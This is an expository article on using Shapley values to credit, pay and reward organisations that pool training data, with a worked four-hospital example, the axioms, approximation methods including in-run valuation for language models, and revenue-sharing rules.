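# Shapley values as a rule for allocating training data among collaborating parties

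## Pooled training data and the Shapley value

Organisations that each hold a modest dataset can often train a better machine-learning model together than any of them could alone. Hospitals pool scans to detect tumours, and libraries pool manuscripts to train software that reads old handwriting. Once they agree to pool, they must decide whether each of them receives data, a model, money, or some mixture. One common rule starts by giving every organisation a score, its Shapley value, which is the average improvement its data bring when added to the possible groups of the others. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced the value in 1953, long before it was applied to training data, as part of cooperative game theory, which studies what groups can achieve together and how their members might share the result. Hart (2008), in *Shapley Value*, describes it as an a priori evaluation of a player's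 prospects in a game with several players.

### Parties, coalitions and the utility function

A party is an organisation that holds a dataset and takes part in the collaboration. A coalition is any subset of the parties, and N is the full set of n parties. The utility function v gives the performance v(S) of a model trained on the pooled data of coalition S. Most work, including *Efficient Data Shapley for Weighted Nearest Neighbor Algorithms* (Wang, Mittal and Jia, 2024), defines v(S) as the model's accuracy on a validation set (a batch of examples kept out of training). The empty coalition has no data and scores zero. Party i's marginal contribution to coalition S is the change in performance when i joins, v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S).

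A dataset has no Shapley value until somebody has chosen the value function v. Ghorbani and Zou (2019) argue in *What is your data worth?* that a piece of data has no universal value, because its value depends on the learning algorithm, the measure of performance and the rest of the training data. For example, the same patient's record may be worth more or less if the task changes from predicting whether a patient will develop heart disease to predicting the age of onset.

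The parties may not agree on a utility function. Sim, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Collaborative Machine Learning with Incentive-Aware Model Rewards*, imagine two private hospitals that pool records to predict diabetes. One cares most about accurate predictions for women, the other about young patients. Whoever picks the patients in the validation set decides whose data will look valuable. Sim and colleagues instead measure how much a dataset reduces uncertainty about the model's parameters, which needs no validation set, though they concede that accuracy would be a better measure if the parties could agree on a common test. *Semivalue-based data valuation is arbitrary and gameable* (2025) points out that the usual formalism assumes the players have already agreed on a utility function.

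Shapley (1967) warned economists about an older form of this difficulty in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*. Describing a coalition by a single number implies that the players measure their utility on the same scale and can transfer it freely among themselves. This is a tolerable approximation for money, but much less obviously so for diagnostic accuracy, since a hospital cannot give two percentage points of accuracy to a neighbour and go without them itself.

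Many treatments also assume that more data never hurt, so v never falls as a coalition grows. *A Mechanism for Mutual Fairness in Cooperative Games with Replicable Resources* (Filter, Möller and Özçep, 2025) makes this assumption for all its intended settings, from archives to hospitals and banks. The assumption can fail in real training. Ghorbani and Zou used patient records from 22 health centres in the UK Biobank, a large British medical database, and valued each centre as a single source. For predicting colon cancer, the Nottingham centre had a clearly negative value. They guess that this is because age is the strongest predictor of colon cancer in the general population, but the diagnosed and healthy patients in the Nottingham records did not differ significantly in age.

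### Credit, payment and access

People use Shapley values to answer three questions that are easily confused: how much each party's data contributed to the joint model (credit), how the parties should split any money the model earns (payment), and which data, or what quality of model, each party should receive (access).

Deciding how much credit each party gets does not settle the other two questions. Chen (2019), in *Fair Multi-party Machine Learning*, an undergraduate dissertation from the National University of Singapore, treats measuring contributions and choosing rewards as separate challenges, and criticizes earlier work on data for stopping after the measurement. Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Data Markets*, similarly separate payment from access. They discuss the Shapley value under revenue allocation, which is the division of jointly earned money among the data's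 suppliers. They place the distribution of data products to those who want them under resource division, where they list quite different standards, such as envy-freeness (nobody would rather have another's bundle).

The Shapley formula is best suited to dividing payments. In *Towards Efficient Data Valuation Based on the Shapley Value* (2019), Jia, Dao and colleagues describe a system they were building with one of the largest hospitals in the United States. Patients submit medical records to a data market, and analysts pay to train models on them. The analysts' money is a fixed sum to be divided among the patients, so paying one patient more leaves less for the others.

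Shapley's own illustrations also involve dividing something so that one party's share reduces what is left for the others. In one, a landlord owns a cornfield, peasants supply the labour, and the Shapley value divides the crop between them, so a larger share for the landlord leaves less for the peasants.

A party can copy a dataset or a trained model at almost no cost, and any number of parties can use the copies at once. Zhang and colleagues call these properties replicability and non-rivalry, and note that land, labour and capital have neither. Chen gives an example in which each of two parties has data worth 1 alone, and the pooled data are worth 2. The Shapley value divides this total of 2 equally, so each party gets 1, which is what it had before pooling. Yet both could receive the full model, which is worth 2 to each of them. Sim and colleagues point out more generally that the parties'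 rewards can sum to more than v(N). The only hard limit is that no party can receive a model better than the whole pool supports.

Parties may be unwilling to share data even when it is easy to copy, because they paid to collect it and a rival could use a copy to compete with them. Zhang and colleagues class this competitive effect as a negative externality. There can therefore be good reasons to withhold data from someone, but scarcity, which the Shapley value was designed to handle, is not one of them.

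### The formula

Let the parties join the pool one at a time, in random order, with every order equally likely. Credit each party with the improvement it causes at the moment it joins. Its Shapley value is the average of that credit over all orders. Collecting the orders in which the same coalition S has arrived before party i gives the usual formula:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

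The term in square brackets is i's marginal contribution to S. The fraction in front is the probability that the members of S, and nobody else, come before i. There are |S|! ways to arrange the parties before i, (n − |S| − 1)! ways to arrange those after, and n! orders in all. With four parties, the weight is 1/4 for the empty coalition and for the coalition of all three others, and 1/12 for each coalition of one or two others.

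Suppose four hospitals, A, B, C and D, want to train a diagnostic model. A, B and C hold identical records, and D holds different ones. In the test set, 60% of patients resemble those of A, B and C, and 40% resemble those of D. A model diagnoses a patient correctly if its training data includes records of similar patients, and incorrectly otherwise. The accuracy v(S) of a model trained on the pooled records of a group S is therefore 0.6 if S contains at least one of A, B and C, plus 0.4 if it contains D. A, B or C alone reaches 0.6, and so do A and B together. A and D together reach 1.0, as do all four hospitals.

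Hospital D adds 0.4 whenever it arrives, so its Shapley value is 0.4. Hospital A adds 0.6 if it arrives before both B and C, and nothing otherwise. That happens in a third of the orders (8 of the 24), so A's value is 0.6 × 1/3 = 0.2. The subset formula gives the same result. A's marginal contribution is 0.6 to the empty coalition (weight 1/4), 0.6 to the coalition {D} (weight 1/12), and zero to every other coalition. B and C contribute in the same way as A, so each also has a value of 0.2. The four values add up to 1.0, the performance of the full pool.

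If an outside buyer paid $1 million for the joint model, these values would give A, B and C $200,000 each and D $400,000. They translate less directly into an allocation of data, because all four hospitals could have all the records and score 1.0 each. A's records also have a value of 0.2 but would be useless to B, which already has them.

The Shapley values depend on the test set as well as the records. If 30% of the test patients had resembled those of A, B and C, and 70% those of D, the values would have been 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.7, even though no party's records had changed.

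### Two simpler scores, and the move into machine learning

Two simpler scores avoid averaging over coalitions, but each has a flaw that the four-hospital example illustrates. The first is v({i}), the performance a party's data achieve alone. The second is the leave-one-out value, v(N) − v(N \ {i}), which is the performance lost when that party's data are removed from the full pool.

| Score | A | B | C | D | Total |
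|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone performance | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 2.2 |
| Shapley value | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| Leave-one-out value | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

Stand-alone performance counts the same records three times. Leave-one-out gives no credit for them, because when any one of the three hospitals leaves, two others still cover its patients. Hospital A therefore scores the same under leave-one-out as a hospital with no data, even though A's records alone can bring a model's performance to 0.6. Sim and colleagues object to both scores on these grounds. If one party's data improve at least one coalition more than another party's data would, and never improve any coalition less, the first party should get more, and neither score guarantees this.

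Two groups proposed using the Shapley value for training data at about the same time in 2019: Ghorbani and Zou at Stanford, and Jia and colleagues at Berkeley, ETH Zurich and elsewhere. Wang and colleagues credit both with pioneering the approach. Researchers had already used the formula to choose a model's input variables, and a few had used it to price personal data, but in stylised settings where v had a simple form they could work out by hand. The 2019 papers took v to be whatever a real learning algorithm produces. This made the method general but computationally demanding, because an exact calculation needs a trained model for every coalition, which means 15 models for four parties and over a million for twenty.

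Both groups wrote mainly about individual records and the people behind them, and much later work also values individual records, to find mislabelled examples or choose which points to train on. The formula works equally well when each player is a whole dataset, as with the 22 health centres, which is the case that matters when organisations pool data. In this setting, *An Asymptotic Analysis of the Shapley Value for Dataset Valuation* (2026) examines how one data owner's exact Shapley value changes as the number of other owners grows.

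### Four axioms

Many formulas would give plausible numbers for the four hospitals. The standard argument for the Shapley value is that only it satisfies four conditions, or axioms. *The Shapley Value in Machine Learning* (Rozemberczki, Watson and colleagues, 2022) states the theorem in its usual modern form.

Efficiency requires the values to add up to v(N). For datasets, this means the scores account for the whole performance of the joint model, with nothing left over and nothing counted twice. Symmetry requires equal values for two parties whose data make the same difference to every coalition that contains neither of them, so hospitals with identical records get identical scores whatever their size or reputation. Under the null player axiom, a party whose data never change the performance of any coalition gets zero. Additivity concerns two utility functions, v and w: a party's value under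 v + w must equal its value under v plus its value under w. If the pool serves two tasks, a party's score for both together is the sum of its scores for each. (Many authors call this linearity, and add that doubling v must double the values.)

Shapley's own list had only three axioms, according to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Shapley value* entry, because his efficiency axiom also covered the null player. It says that if some group of players accounts for everything that happens in the game, its members must share the whole proceeds, so anyone outside the group gets zero.

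The axioms determine the hospitals' values without averaging over orders. The test set contains two kinds of patient, so v is the sum of one function for the 60% and another for the 40%. On the 60%, D is a null player and gets zero, while A, B and C are symmetric and by efficiency must share 0.6, which gives them 0.2 each. On the 40%, A, B and C are null players and D gets all 0.4. By additivity, each hospital's value is the sum of its values on the two parts. The general proof is similar. Any utility function can be written as a sum of elementary ones, in each of which a particular group of parties is jointly indispensable and everybody else is irrelevant. For each elementary function, the three axioms other than additivity determine every party's value.

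### Which axioms fail for data

Anyone who accepts all four axioms must also accept the Shapley value, so critics have challenged the axioms. They have raised some objections to each one as it applies to data.

The null player axiom has drawn the fewest objections, and it is hard to fault as a statement about credit. It looks harsher as a rule about access, because it would deny a model to a hospital with nothing useful to contribute, even though a copy costs nothing to make. There is also some evidence that people do not follow the axiom. *Approximating the Core via Iterative Coalition Sampling* (2024) cites a behavioural study whose participants violated both the null player axiom and additivity. These results don't settle what is fair, but hospitals would have to accept the rule voluntarily, so it should not seem strange to them.

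Symmetry ignores where data come from. Zheng, Huang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Rethinking Data Value* that treating sources as interchangeable fails when some data are duplicates or modified versions of others, and when a model learns from its sources in a fixed sequence. Suppose B and C had copied their records from A. The utility function measures only performance, so it would not change, and under symmetry A, B and C would still receive 0.2 each. Giving A the credit requires dropping the axiom, for example by averaging only over the orders in which A arrives before B and C. A then receives 0.6, B and C nothing, and D still 0.4. Game theorists have long had rules of this kind, called quasi-values, but according to *Towards Data Valuation via Asymmetric Data Shapley* (2024), nobody had yet studied their use in data valuation. To use them, somebody must establish who had the data first.

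The dispute over additivity is more technical, but I think it matters in a data market because payments depend on it.

Ghorbani and Zou defend the additivity axiom by arguing that overall performance is a sum over test patients, so a party's value for the whole test set should be the sum of its values for the individual patients. Yan and Procaccia (2021), in *If You Like Shapley Then You'll Love the Core*, reply that one can define v on the whole test set from the outset, which leaves nothing to add up. That works for a single fixed task, but less well for a pool that serves several paying applications, the case Jia and colleagues have in mind. Without additivity, a party's income from such a pool could depend on whether the accountant treats two applications as one job or as two.

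Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) raise a different objection in *Nonlinear Axiomatic Attribution for Cooperative Games*. With four parties, v consists of fifteen numbers, one for each non-empty coalition, but there are only four Shapley values, so summarizing v this way loses information. Because the Shapley value is linear, some changes can be added to any utility function without altering any party's Shapley value. Li and colleagues prove that such changes can alter which ranking of the parties is best, where a ranking is good if performance stays high as the parties join in ranked order. They also give two four-party utility functions for which the Shapley ranking is the best possible for each function separately but the worst possible for their sum. The example is valid but artificial. It was found by random search, and its utilities swing between −10 and 9 from one coalition to the next,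 unlike the accuracy of a diagnostic model.

Of the Shapley axioms, efficiency has lost the most support. Kwon and Zou, in *Beta Shapley* (2021), call it "not essential in ML settings" because multiplying every score by the same constant breaks efficiency but doesn't change the ranking. *Is Data Shapley Not Better than Random in Data Selection?* (2026) lists it as a desirable extra rather than an axiom of equitable valuation. Without efficiency, the other three axioms admit a family of rules called semivalues, including the Shapley value. Each semivalue is a weighted average of a party's marginal contributions, and semivalues differ in how much weight they give to coalitions of each size.

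Without efficiency, however, the other three axioms do not determine the Shapley value even up to a constant factor. Ghorbani and Zou, who left efficiency off their list of conditions, stated that they do. The Banzhaf value, which gives every coalition the same weight, satisfies all three, but for the four hospitals it gives 0.15, 0.15, 0.15 and 0.4, which is not a multiple of the Shapley values. Leave-one-out also satisfies all three. Ghorbani and Zou reject it as inequitable, but of the four axioms, only efficiency rules it out.

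Whether to keep efficiency depends on what the scores are for. If they are used to split an analyst's payment, the shares must add up to that payment, but the total is irrelevant if they are only used to rank datasets. Efficiency is the wrong constraint for handing out copies of a model, so Sim and colleagues replace it with weak efficiency, which requires that at least one party receive a model as good as the full pool can produce. Among the four hospitals, at least one must receive a model that scores 1.0, but the condition doesn't specify what the other three receive.

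## How Shapley values of datasets are computed

Computing the Shapley values of several datasets requires deciding what v(S) measures, then evaluating v for enough coalitions to average the marginal contributions. *A Comprehensive Study of Shapley Value in Data Analytics* (Lin, Wan and colleagues, 2025) expresses the total computing time as the number of evaluations of v multiplied by the time each one takes, and every shortcut reduces one of these factors.

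### What to measure

The usual choice for v(S) is validation accuracy. For language models, developers more often use the loss on held-out text, which increases as the model gives lower probability to the words that actually come next. Loss reflects improvements too small to turn a wrong answer into a right one.

The alternative that Sim and colleagues propose, which needs no held-out cases, is the information gain about the model's parameters θ:

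$$v(S) = I(\theta; D_S) = H(\theta) - H(\theta \mid D_S)$$

H(θ) is the entropy of the parameters (a standard measure of uncertainty) before anyone sees the data, and H(θ | D_S) is their entropy after seeing D_S. For linear regression with Gaussian noise of variance σ² and a Gaussian prior with covariance Σ₀, the reduction in entropy, H(θ) − H(θ | D_S), equals ½ log det(I + σ⁻²Σ₀X_SᵀX_S), where X_S holds the inputs of the records in S. If the model has a single unknown number and the noise and prior variances are both 1, then m records reduce the entropy by ½ ln(1 + m). The first record adds 0.35 to this reduction, the second 0.20 and the tenth 0.05.

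The regression formula uses only the inputs, so a hospital with wrong diagnoses in its records scores as well as one with correct diagnoses. The formula also treats every record as a new measurement, even when it duplicates another. Suppose each of the four hospitals holds one record, and the model has one unknown number for each kind of patient. The identical records of A, B and C then count as three measurements with a combined value of ½ ln 4 = 0.69, so each of these hospitals gets 0.23, while D gets 0.35. If the duplicates were removed first, A, B and C would share 0.35 and get 0.12 each. The 60/40 mix of test patients doesn't affect the values in either case.

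### The cost of exact values

A group of n parties has 2ⁿ − 1 non-empty coalitions, and each coalition requires a separate model. If each model takes ten minutes to train, the computation takes about a week for ten parties and about twenty years for twenty. An exact calculation for the 22 health centres that Ghorbani and Zou valued would have required over four million models. Jia and colleagues note that the most general form of the problem can be #P-complete, so computer scientists expect no fast exact method for an arbitrary v.

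Groups of organisations are often small, however. With ten parties or fewer and a model that trains quickly, an analyst can train a model on every combination of the parties' data. A harder problem may be that somebody has to do this training, possibly before the parties have agreed to share any data. Lin and colleagues describe encryption methods that avoid exposing the data, but these add computation to every evaluation.

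### Sampling the orders

Permutation sampling averages over a random sample of orders instead of all of them. For the four hospitals, the analyst draws an order, say D, B, A, C, and trains a new model each time a hospital joins. Accuracy is 0.4 with D alone, rises to 1.0 when B joins, and stays there, so D earns 0.4, B earns 0.6, and A and C earn nothing. If the next order is A, D, C, B, then A earns 0.6, D earns 0.4, and B and C earn nothing. The averages after two orders are 0.3 for A, 0.3 for B, 0 for C and 0.4 for D.

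These estimates add up to 1.0 after any number of orders, because the credits within each order add up to the accuracy of the full pool. D's estimate is exact because D adds 0.4 wherever it comes in the order. The other three estimates need more orders to become precise. A's marginal contribution is 0.6 with probability 1/3 and 0 otherwise, so its mean is 0.2 and its standard deviation is √0.08, or about 0.28. After 1,000 orders, the standard error is 0.28/√1,000, or about 0.009. Reducing it to 0.001 would take 80,000 orders.

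Even then, sampling can violate symmetry. Each order gives 0.6 to exactly one of A, B and C. Since 1,000 is not divisible by three, the three identical hospitals cannot all have the same estimate after 1,000 orders.

Jia and colleagues give a guarantee for any v with a bounded range r. To keep the total error (the square root of the summed squared errors) below ε with probability at least 1 − δ, it is enough to sample

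$$m = \frac{2r^2 n}{\epsilon^2}\,\log\frac{2n}{\delta}$$

orders. Each order needs up to n models, so the number of models grows like n² log n. The guarantee is very cautious. For the four hospitals, with ε and δ both at 0.05, it asks for about 16,000 orders, although about 290 would be enough.

Pairing each order with its reverse makes the estimate more accurate for the same number of models. If A comes first among the three identical hospitals in one order, it comes last among them in the reverse, so high and low draws tend to cancel. For hospital A, this halves the variance. Lin and colleagues list paired sampling among the standard ways to reduce error and find that sampling of this general kind is still the most widely used approach.

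Ghorbani and Zou further reduce the number of models to train by stopping early, a method they call truncated Monte Carlo. Once accuracy comes within a chosen tolerance of the full pool's, the analyst assigns zero to every later party in that order. In the order D, B, A, C, accuracy reaches 1.0 when B joins, so the last two models are unnecessary. Across all orders, the four hospitals need an average of 2.75 models per order instead of four. Truncation cannot change a party's expected value by more than the tolerance if v never falls as a coalition grows, but this bound no longer holds if v can fall.

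An error smaller than the tolerance can still be large relative to a specialist's value. Suppose only 1% of test patients resembled D's, and the tolerance were two percentage points. As soon as A, B or C joined, accuracy would reach 0.99 and the analyst would stop. D would get its 0.01 only when it came first, so its estimated value would be 0.0025 instead of 0.01. A hospital with records of a rare disease should ask what tolerance the analyst is using.

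### Group testing

In permutation sampling, each trained model helps estimate the values of at most two parties, the one that has just joined and the one that joins next. Jia and colleagues designed a method in which one model can help estimate every party's value. They borrowed the idea from group testing, in which a laboratory mixes many samples and tests the mixture.

The analyst picks a coalition size k with probability proportional to 1/k + 1/(n − k), draws a random coalition of that size, and trains one model on its data. The model's score is evidence for each member over each non-member. If the coalition is {A, D} and its model scores 1.0, that is evidence for A and D over B and C, but it does not help compare A with D. With these probabilities, the average evidence for one party over another, multiplied by a known constant, equals the difference between their Shapley values. These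 differences and the known total v(N) determine every party's value.

This takes on the order of n(log n)² models, for the same kind of guarantee as permutation sampling. *A Note on "Towards Efficient Data Valuation Based on the Shapley Value"* (Wang and Jia, 2023) reports that several later studies saw no observable improvement over permutation sampling, despite the apparently large theoretical advantage. Wang and Jia also saw none when they tested their own improved version. A model provides no evidence for comparing two parties that are both in the coalition or both outside it. By their formula, this happens for 45% of models with four parties and 87% with a thousand. Permutation sampling also measures marginal contributions directly, so its estimates vary less when there are few parties, as is usual when the parties are organisations.

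### Nearest neighbours and learned estimators

For one simple model, the nearest-neighbour classifier, the exact values can be computed without sampling. The classifier labels a new case from the K most similar training records. A record can affect the prediction only if it is among those K, so its marginal contribution takes just a few possible values, and one can count the coalitions that produce each.

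With K = 1, number the records from the closest to the test case (1) to the farthest (N), and let cᵢ be 1 if record i has the correct label and 0 if not. The Shapley values then follow one after another, starting with the farthest record:

$$s_N = \frac{c_N}{N}, \qquad s_i = s_{i+1} + \frac{c_i - c_{i+1}}{i}$$

If only the middle one of three records has the wrong label, their values are 5/6, −1/6 and 1/3. These add up to 1 because the full set classifies the case correctly. Sorting the records takes most of the computing time, about N log N steps per test case.

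Shapley values are harder to compute for weighted K-nearest-neighbour classifiers, in which closer neighbours count for more. With N records and K neighbours, the earlier exact method took on the order of Nᴷ steps, which is 10¹⁵ for 1,000 records and K = 5. Wang and colleagues reduced this to quadratic time by rounding the weights and scoring only the predicted label, not the classifier's confidence.

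Analysts often apply these formulas to features extracted by a neural network, using the nearest-neighbour model as a stand-in for a more complicated one. The values are then exact for the nearest-neighbour model but not guaranteed to be accurate for the model the parties want. The formulas also treat each record as a player, and the values of a hospital's records need not add up to the value of the hospital as a single player. If A held 100 copies of a record and B held one, A's copies would receive 100/101 of the credit for it, whereas A and B would split the credit equally if each party were a single player.

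Another approach is to train a neural network to predict Shapley values. In *Fast-DataShapley*, Sun, Xiong and colleagues (2025) train one that takes a single prediction of the main model and estimates how much each provider's data contributed to the model's confidence in it. Lin and colleagues warn that such predictors need plenty of true Shapley values to learn from. Sun and colleagues avoid this need by training the network on v itself, which is possible because Shapley values solve a weighted least-squares problem. They still have to train many models at the start to compute v for many coalitions. The network can then estimate the data's contributions to new predictions in real time, with an accuracy that depends on how well it has learned.

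Stopping the training of the coalition models after a few passes through the data, or grouping the providers, can reduce the initial computation. With 100 providers in ten equal groups, the calculation for one provider has 19 players: the ten members of its own group and the nine other groups.

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Shapley Computation*, consider how to update the values when a new party arrives. They keep a table with a row for each party and a column for each task, and recompute only the columns that the newcomer affects. Suppose a fifth hospital with the same records as D joined the four. On the 40% of patients who resemble D's, the two would share the credit and get 0.2 each, but the values of A, B and C would not change. Yang and colleagues report reducing computation by up to three orders of magnitude. Their method assumes that each task depends on only a few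 contributors. If ignoring everyone else changes v by at most ε, the error in a Shapley value is at most 2ε. Nearest-neighbour models and decision trees fit this assumption well, but a large neural network is a less obvious fit because every record adjusts shared parameters.

### Language models

Retraining even a modest language model thousands of times is out of the question. Wang, Mittal and colleagues (2024), in *Data Shapley in One Training Run*, instead compute values during the one run that produces the model. A network learns in many small steps, each of which adjusts its parameters using a batch of records. For each step, they work out how much the validation loss would have fallen if the step had used only part of the batch. Because the steps are small, this fall is close to a sum of separate terms, one per record, and each record's Shapley value is then simply its own term. Over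 the whole run, a record z has the value

$$\phi_z \approx \sum_t \eta_t \; g_t(z) \cdot g_t(\text{val})$$

where the sum covers the steps whose batch includes z. Here η_t is the size of step t. The gradients g_t(z) and g_t(val) are the directions in which the loss on record z and the loss on the validation case rise fastest at that step. A record scores well if the adjustments that help the model fit it also help with the validation case. A party's value, in this approximation, is the sum over its records.

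Wang and colleagues tested this on GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model, in a run of about four days on one graphics processor. The approximation was generally within 10% of the true change in loss at each step and added negligible running time. A refined version, which lowers a record's value when its batch contains similar records, had errors below 4% but took about twice as long as ordinary training.

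This method measures something different from retraining. It credits A with a share of the improvement in a run where B and C also took part. Nobody trains a model on A's records alone, so the method cannot show that those records would have reached 0.6 by themselves, which a hospital needs to know when deciding whether to join.

The analyst must also have the validation data before training starts, or save copies of the model along the way. Wang and colleagues derived their formula for plain gradient descent, but most modern networks train with Adam, which rescales each adjustment using the history of earlier ones. Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *In-Run Data Shapley for Adam Optimizer*, valued the same records under both methods by retraining and found a correlation of only 0.06. Some of that disagreement may be noise in the retraining estimates, which one could check by valuing the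 records twice under the same method. Ding and colleagues also derived a version of the formula for Adam that keeps about 95% of normal training speed and gives values that correlate above 0.99 with the measured contributions. They report two very different correlations for the plain-descent formula, 0.11 and 0.74, so it is hard to say how much the Adam version improves on it.

Fine-tuning allows a different shortcut. Tamine, Sakhi and colleagues (2025), in *Shapley-Based Data Valuation for LLM Alignment via Sequential Preference Optimization*, study models that learn from pairs of preferred and rejected answers supplied by several sources. They train on one source after another. If every stage reached its exact optimum, each source would change the log-probability of an answer by a fixed amount, whatever came before. One could then reconstruct the model for any coalition S from models trained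 on single sources:

$$\log \pi_S(y \mid x) = \log \pi_0(y \mid x) + \sum_{i \in S} \bigl[\log \pi_i(y \mid x) - \log \pi_0(y \mid x)\bigr] + \text{constant}$$

Here π₀ is the original model, πᵢ is the model trained on source i alone, and the constant depends on the prompt x but not on the answer y. Ten sources need ten training runs instead of 1,023. The analyst must still score all the coalitions, but can do so by adding stored numbers. Real training stops short of the optimum, so the reconstruction is only approximate.

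Training in sequence also changes what v measures. By this formula, three identical sources move the model three times as far as one, whereas pooling identical data would not change the optimum. For hospitals like A, B and C, the two procedures could therefore give different values.

| Method | Models to train | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Exact calculation | 2ⁿ − 1 | none |
| Permutation sampling | order of n² log n | below ε with probability at least 1 − δ |
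| Truncated sampling | fewer per order | adds at most the tolerance, if v never falls |
| Group testing | order of n(log n)² | below ε with probability at least 1 − δ |
| Nearest-neighbour formula | none | none for that model, no bound for others |
| Learned estimator | many at the start, then none | depends on how well the network learns |
| Single training run | 1 | under 10% or 4% per step on GPT-2 small |
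| Sequential fine-tuning | n | none if every stage reaches its optimum |

### What happens as more parties join

*An Asymptotic Analysis of the Shapley Value for Dataset Valuation* follows one party with a fixed dataset while others join, each drawn at random from the same population of data owners. When party i joins a coalition of k others, its data make up a fraction of the pool that is roughly nᵢ/(k n̄), where nᵢ is the size of its dataset and n̄ the average size. The change in performance is about this fraction times a number cᵢ, which measures how usefully the party's data differ from the population's. The Shapley value gives equal weight to every coalition size, so averaging over k gives, for I parties,

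$$\phi_i \approx \frac{n_i}{\bar n}\; c_i\; \frac{1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \dots + \tfrac{1}{I-1}}{I}$$

The last factor shrinks like log I / I, from 0.28 for ten parties to 0.052 for a hundred and 0.0075 for a thousand. The average error of the approximation shrinks faster, like 1/I.

A dataset's value therefore depends heavily on who else takes part. If A and D were the only hospitals, A's value would be 0.6. It falls to 0.3 when B joins and to 0.2 when C joins too, though A's records haven't changed. If the newcomers resembled D, A's value would stay at 0.6. A contract that fixes each party's share at the start will soon be out of date if the membership changes.

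The result assumes that performance depends smoothly on the mix of data in the pool, and not at all on the amount. A dataset with exactly the same mix as the population therefore has a cᵢ of zero, even though in practice more data of the same kind usually help. Under this assumption, the cᵢ measure departures from the population's average, so their average across the population, weighted by dataset size, is zero. In a large enough pool, some parties therefore have negative values unless no party's data differ in a way that affects performance.

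Small values are also harder to estimate. An error of 0.01 is minor when the value is 0.2 but makes the estimate useless when the value is 0.0075. *An Asymptotic Analysis* shows that permutation sampling guarantees a small relative error, even in the worst case, if the number of orders far exceeds I²/(log I)², which is about 21,000 for a thousand parties. In a simulation with up to 3,500 parties, the error fell faster than the theory required because most marginal contributions in a large pool are small and vary little. The simulation ran in under a minute because v was a simple formula and no model had to be trained.

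### Noise and unstable rankings

Two training runs on the same data give different accuracies because training involves random choices, such as the starting parameters and the order of the records. In their paper on single-run values, Wang and colleagues give this randomness as one reason to avoid retraining, since it makes the scores highly unstable.

Suppose accuracy varies between runs with a standard deviation of one percentage point, and the analyst trains one model for each of the four hospitals' 15 coalitions. The computed values of A and B should be equal, but their difference will have a standard deviation of about 0.75 percentage points, so chance alone will decide which ranks higher. D's lead of 20 points over A is too large for this noise to reverse. Noise therefore reorders parties whose values are close together, which in a large pool may be most of them. If the rules give the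 best model to the top-ranked party, a random seed could determine which party receives it.

A party's data can also vary between queries. *Shapley Value on Uncertain Data* (Jia and Pei, 2026) describes hospitals that, for privacy or licensing reasons, supply a new random batch of 500 records for each query. Each batch gives different Shapley values, so Jia and Pei treat a party's value as a random quantity and estimate its mean and variance. They draw a batch from every party, estimate the values by permutation sampling, and repeat with new batches.

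One test divided records of white wines among ten parties by alcohol content and trained a model to predict quality. Increasing the number of draws of the data from 10 to 200 cut the variance of the estimated mean value by 94%. Keeping 10 draws but sampling ten times as many orders in which the parties join cut it by only 38%. Sampling more orders from a single draw therefore reduces only the smaller source of variance.

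Fresh data may be expensive, so Jia and Pei also tried collecting one pool of records from each party and resampling from it. With a limit of 2,500 records in total and 1,000 orders per draw, the variance was about a tenth of that with fresh batches. But increasing the number of resamples from 50 to 200 brought no improvement, because resampling cannot correct for an unrepresentative pool.

### Changing the weights: Data Banzhaf and Beta Shapley

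Some researchers respond to noise by replacing the Shapley value with another semivalue.

Data Banzhaf weights all coalitions equally, so a party's score is the average performance of the coalitions that include it minus the average of those that do not. Every trained model therefore contributes to every party's estimate. Wang and Jia, who proposed Data Banzhaf, point out that no single way of drawing coalitions allows such a simple calculation for the Shapley value. Equal weights also spread the noise more evenly, since no single model has a large weight. For the four hospitals, the gap between D and A is 0.25 under Banzhaf and 0.20 under Shapley. With one noisy run per coalition, and relative to noise, the Banzhaf gap is about a third larger than the Shapley gap.

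Kwon and Zou proposed Beta Shapley, which has two parameters that shift weight between small and large coalitions. They favour small coalitions because a new dataset makes a large difference to a small pool, while its effect on a large pool can easily be smaller than the noise.

This can reverse the ranking. A adds more than D to an empty pool (0.6 against 0.4), but less than D on average to larger pools.

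| Score | A, B and C (each) | D | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta Shapley, parameters 16 and 1 | 0.53 | 0.40 | 2.00 |
| Beta Shapley, parameters 4 and 1 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 1.60 |
| Shapley | 0.20 | 0.40 | 1.00 |
| Banzhaf | 0.15 | 0.40 | 0.85 |

With parameters of 16 and 1, the empty coalition gets 84% of the weight, and the three hospitals with interchangeable records rank above the one whose records nobody else has. That ranking may suit someone who can buy only one dataset, but it would mislead a group that already has A's records and is looking for a new member.

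## Rules that turn Shapley values into data, models or payments

Hospital A's Shapley value of 0.2 is a score that a formula must still convert into a reward, and the choice of formula matters as much as the score. For the same four hospitals, published rules would give A anything from a model worse than its own to a full copy of the joint model in return for a fee.

### Dividing revenue

If an outside buyer pays P for the joint model, the simplest rule gives party i P × φᵢ / v(N). *On Shapley Value in Data Assemblage Under Independent Utility* (2022) describes this division of a buyer's payment among a group of data owners. Zhang and colleagues list a dozen studies of data markets that allocate revenue by Shapley value.

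The rule works as intended only if v measures what the buyer pays for. Suppose the buyer will pay $1 million for a model with at least 90% accuracy and nothing for a worse one. A coalition then earns money only if it contains D and at least one other hospital. D completes such a coalition whenever it does not come first, which happens in three quarters of the orders. A completes one only when D comes first and A second, which happens in one order out of twelve. D would therefore get $750,000 instead of $400,000, and A, B and C would get about $83,000 each instead of $200,000.

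*An Economic Solution to Copyright Challenges of Generative AI* (2024) proposes dividing royalties separately for each use of a model. When a user generates a picture, the artists whose work trained the model are due royalties in proportion to their Shapley values for that picture. If the four hospitals charged a fee for each diagnosis and divided it this way, D would receive the entire fee for a patient who resembles its own, while A, B and C would split the fee for a patient who resembles theirs. D would then earn 80% of the income if 80% of the paying patients resembled its own, regardless of which patients were in the test set. This accuracy requires a new calculation for every output.

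An early proposal, *Computing a Data Dividend* (2019), uses Owen values for contributors who each supply many records. Owen values average only over orders in which each contributor's records arrive together. Unlike Shapley values, the Owen values of a contributor's records add up to the contributor's own value.

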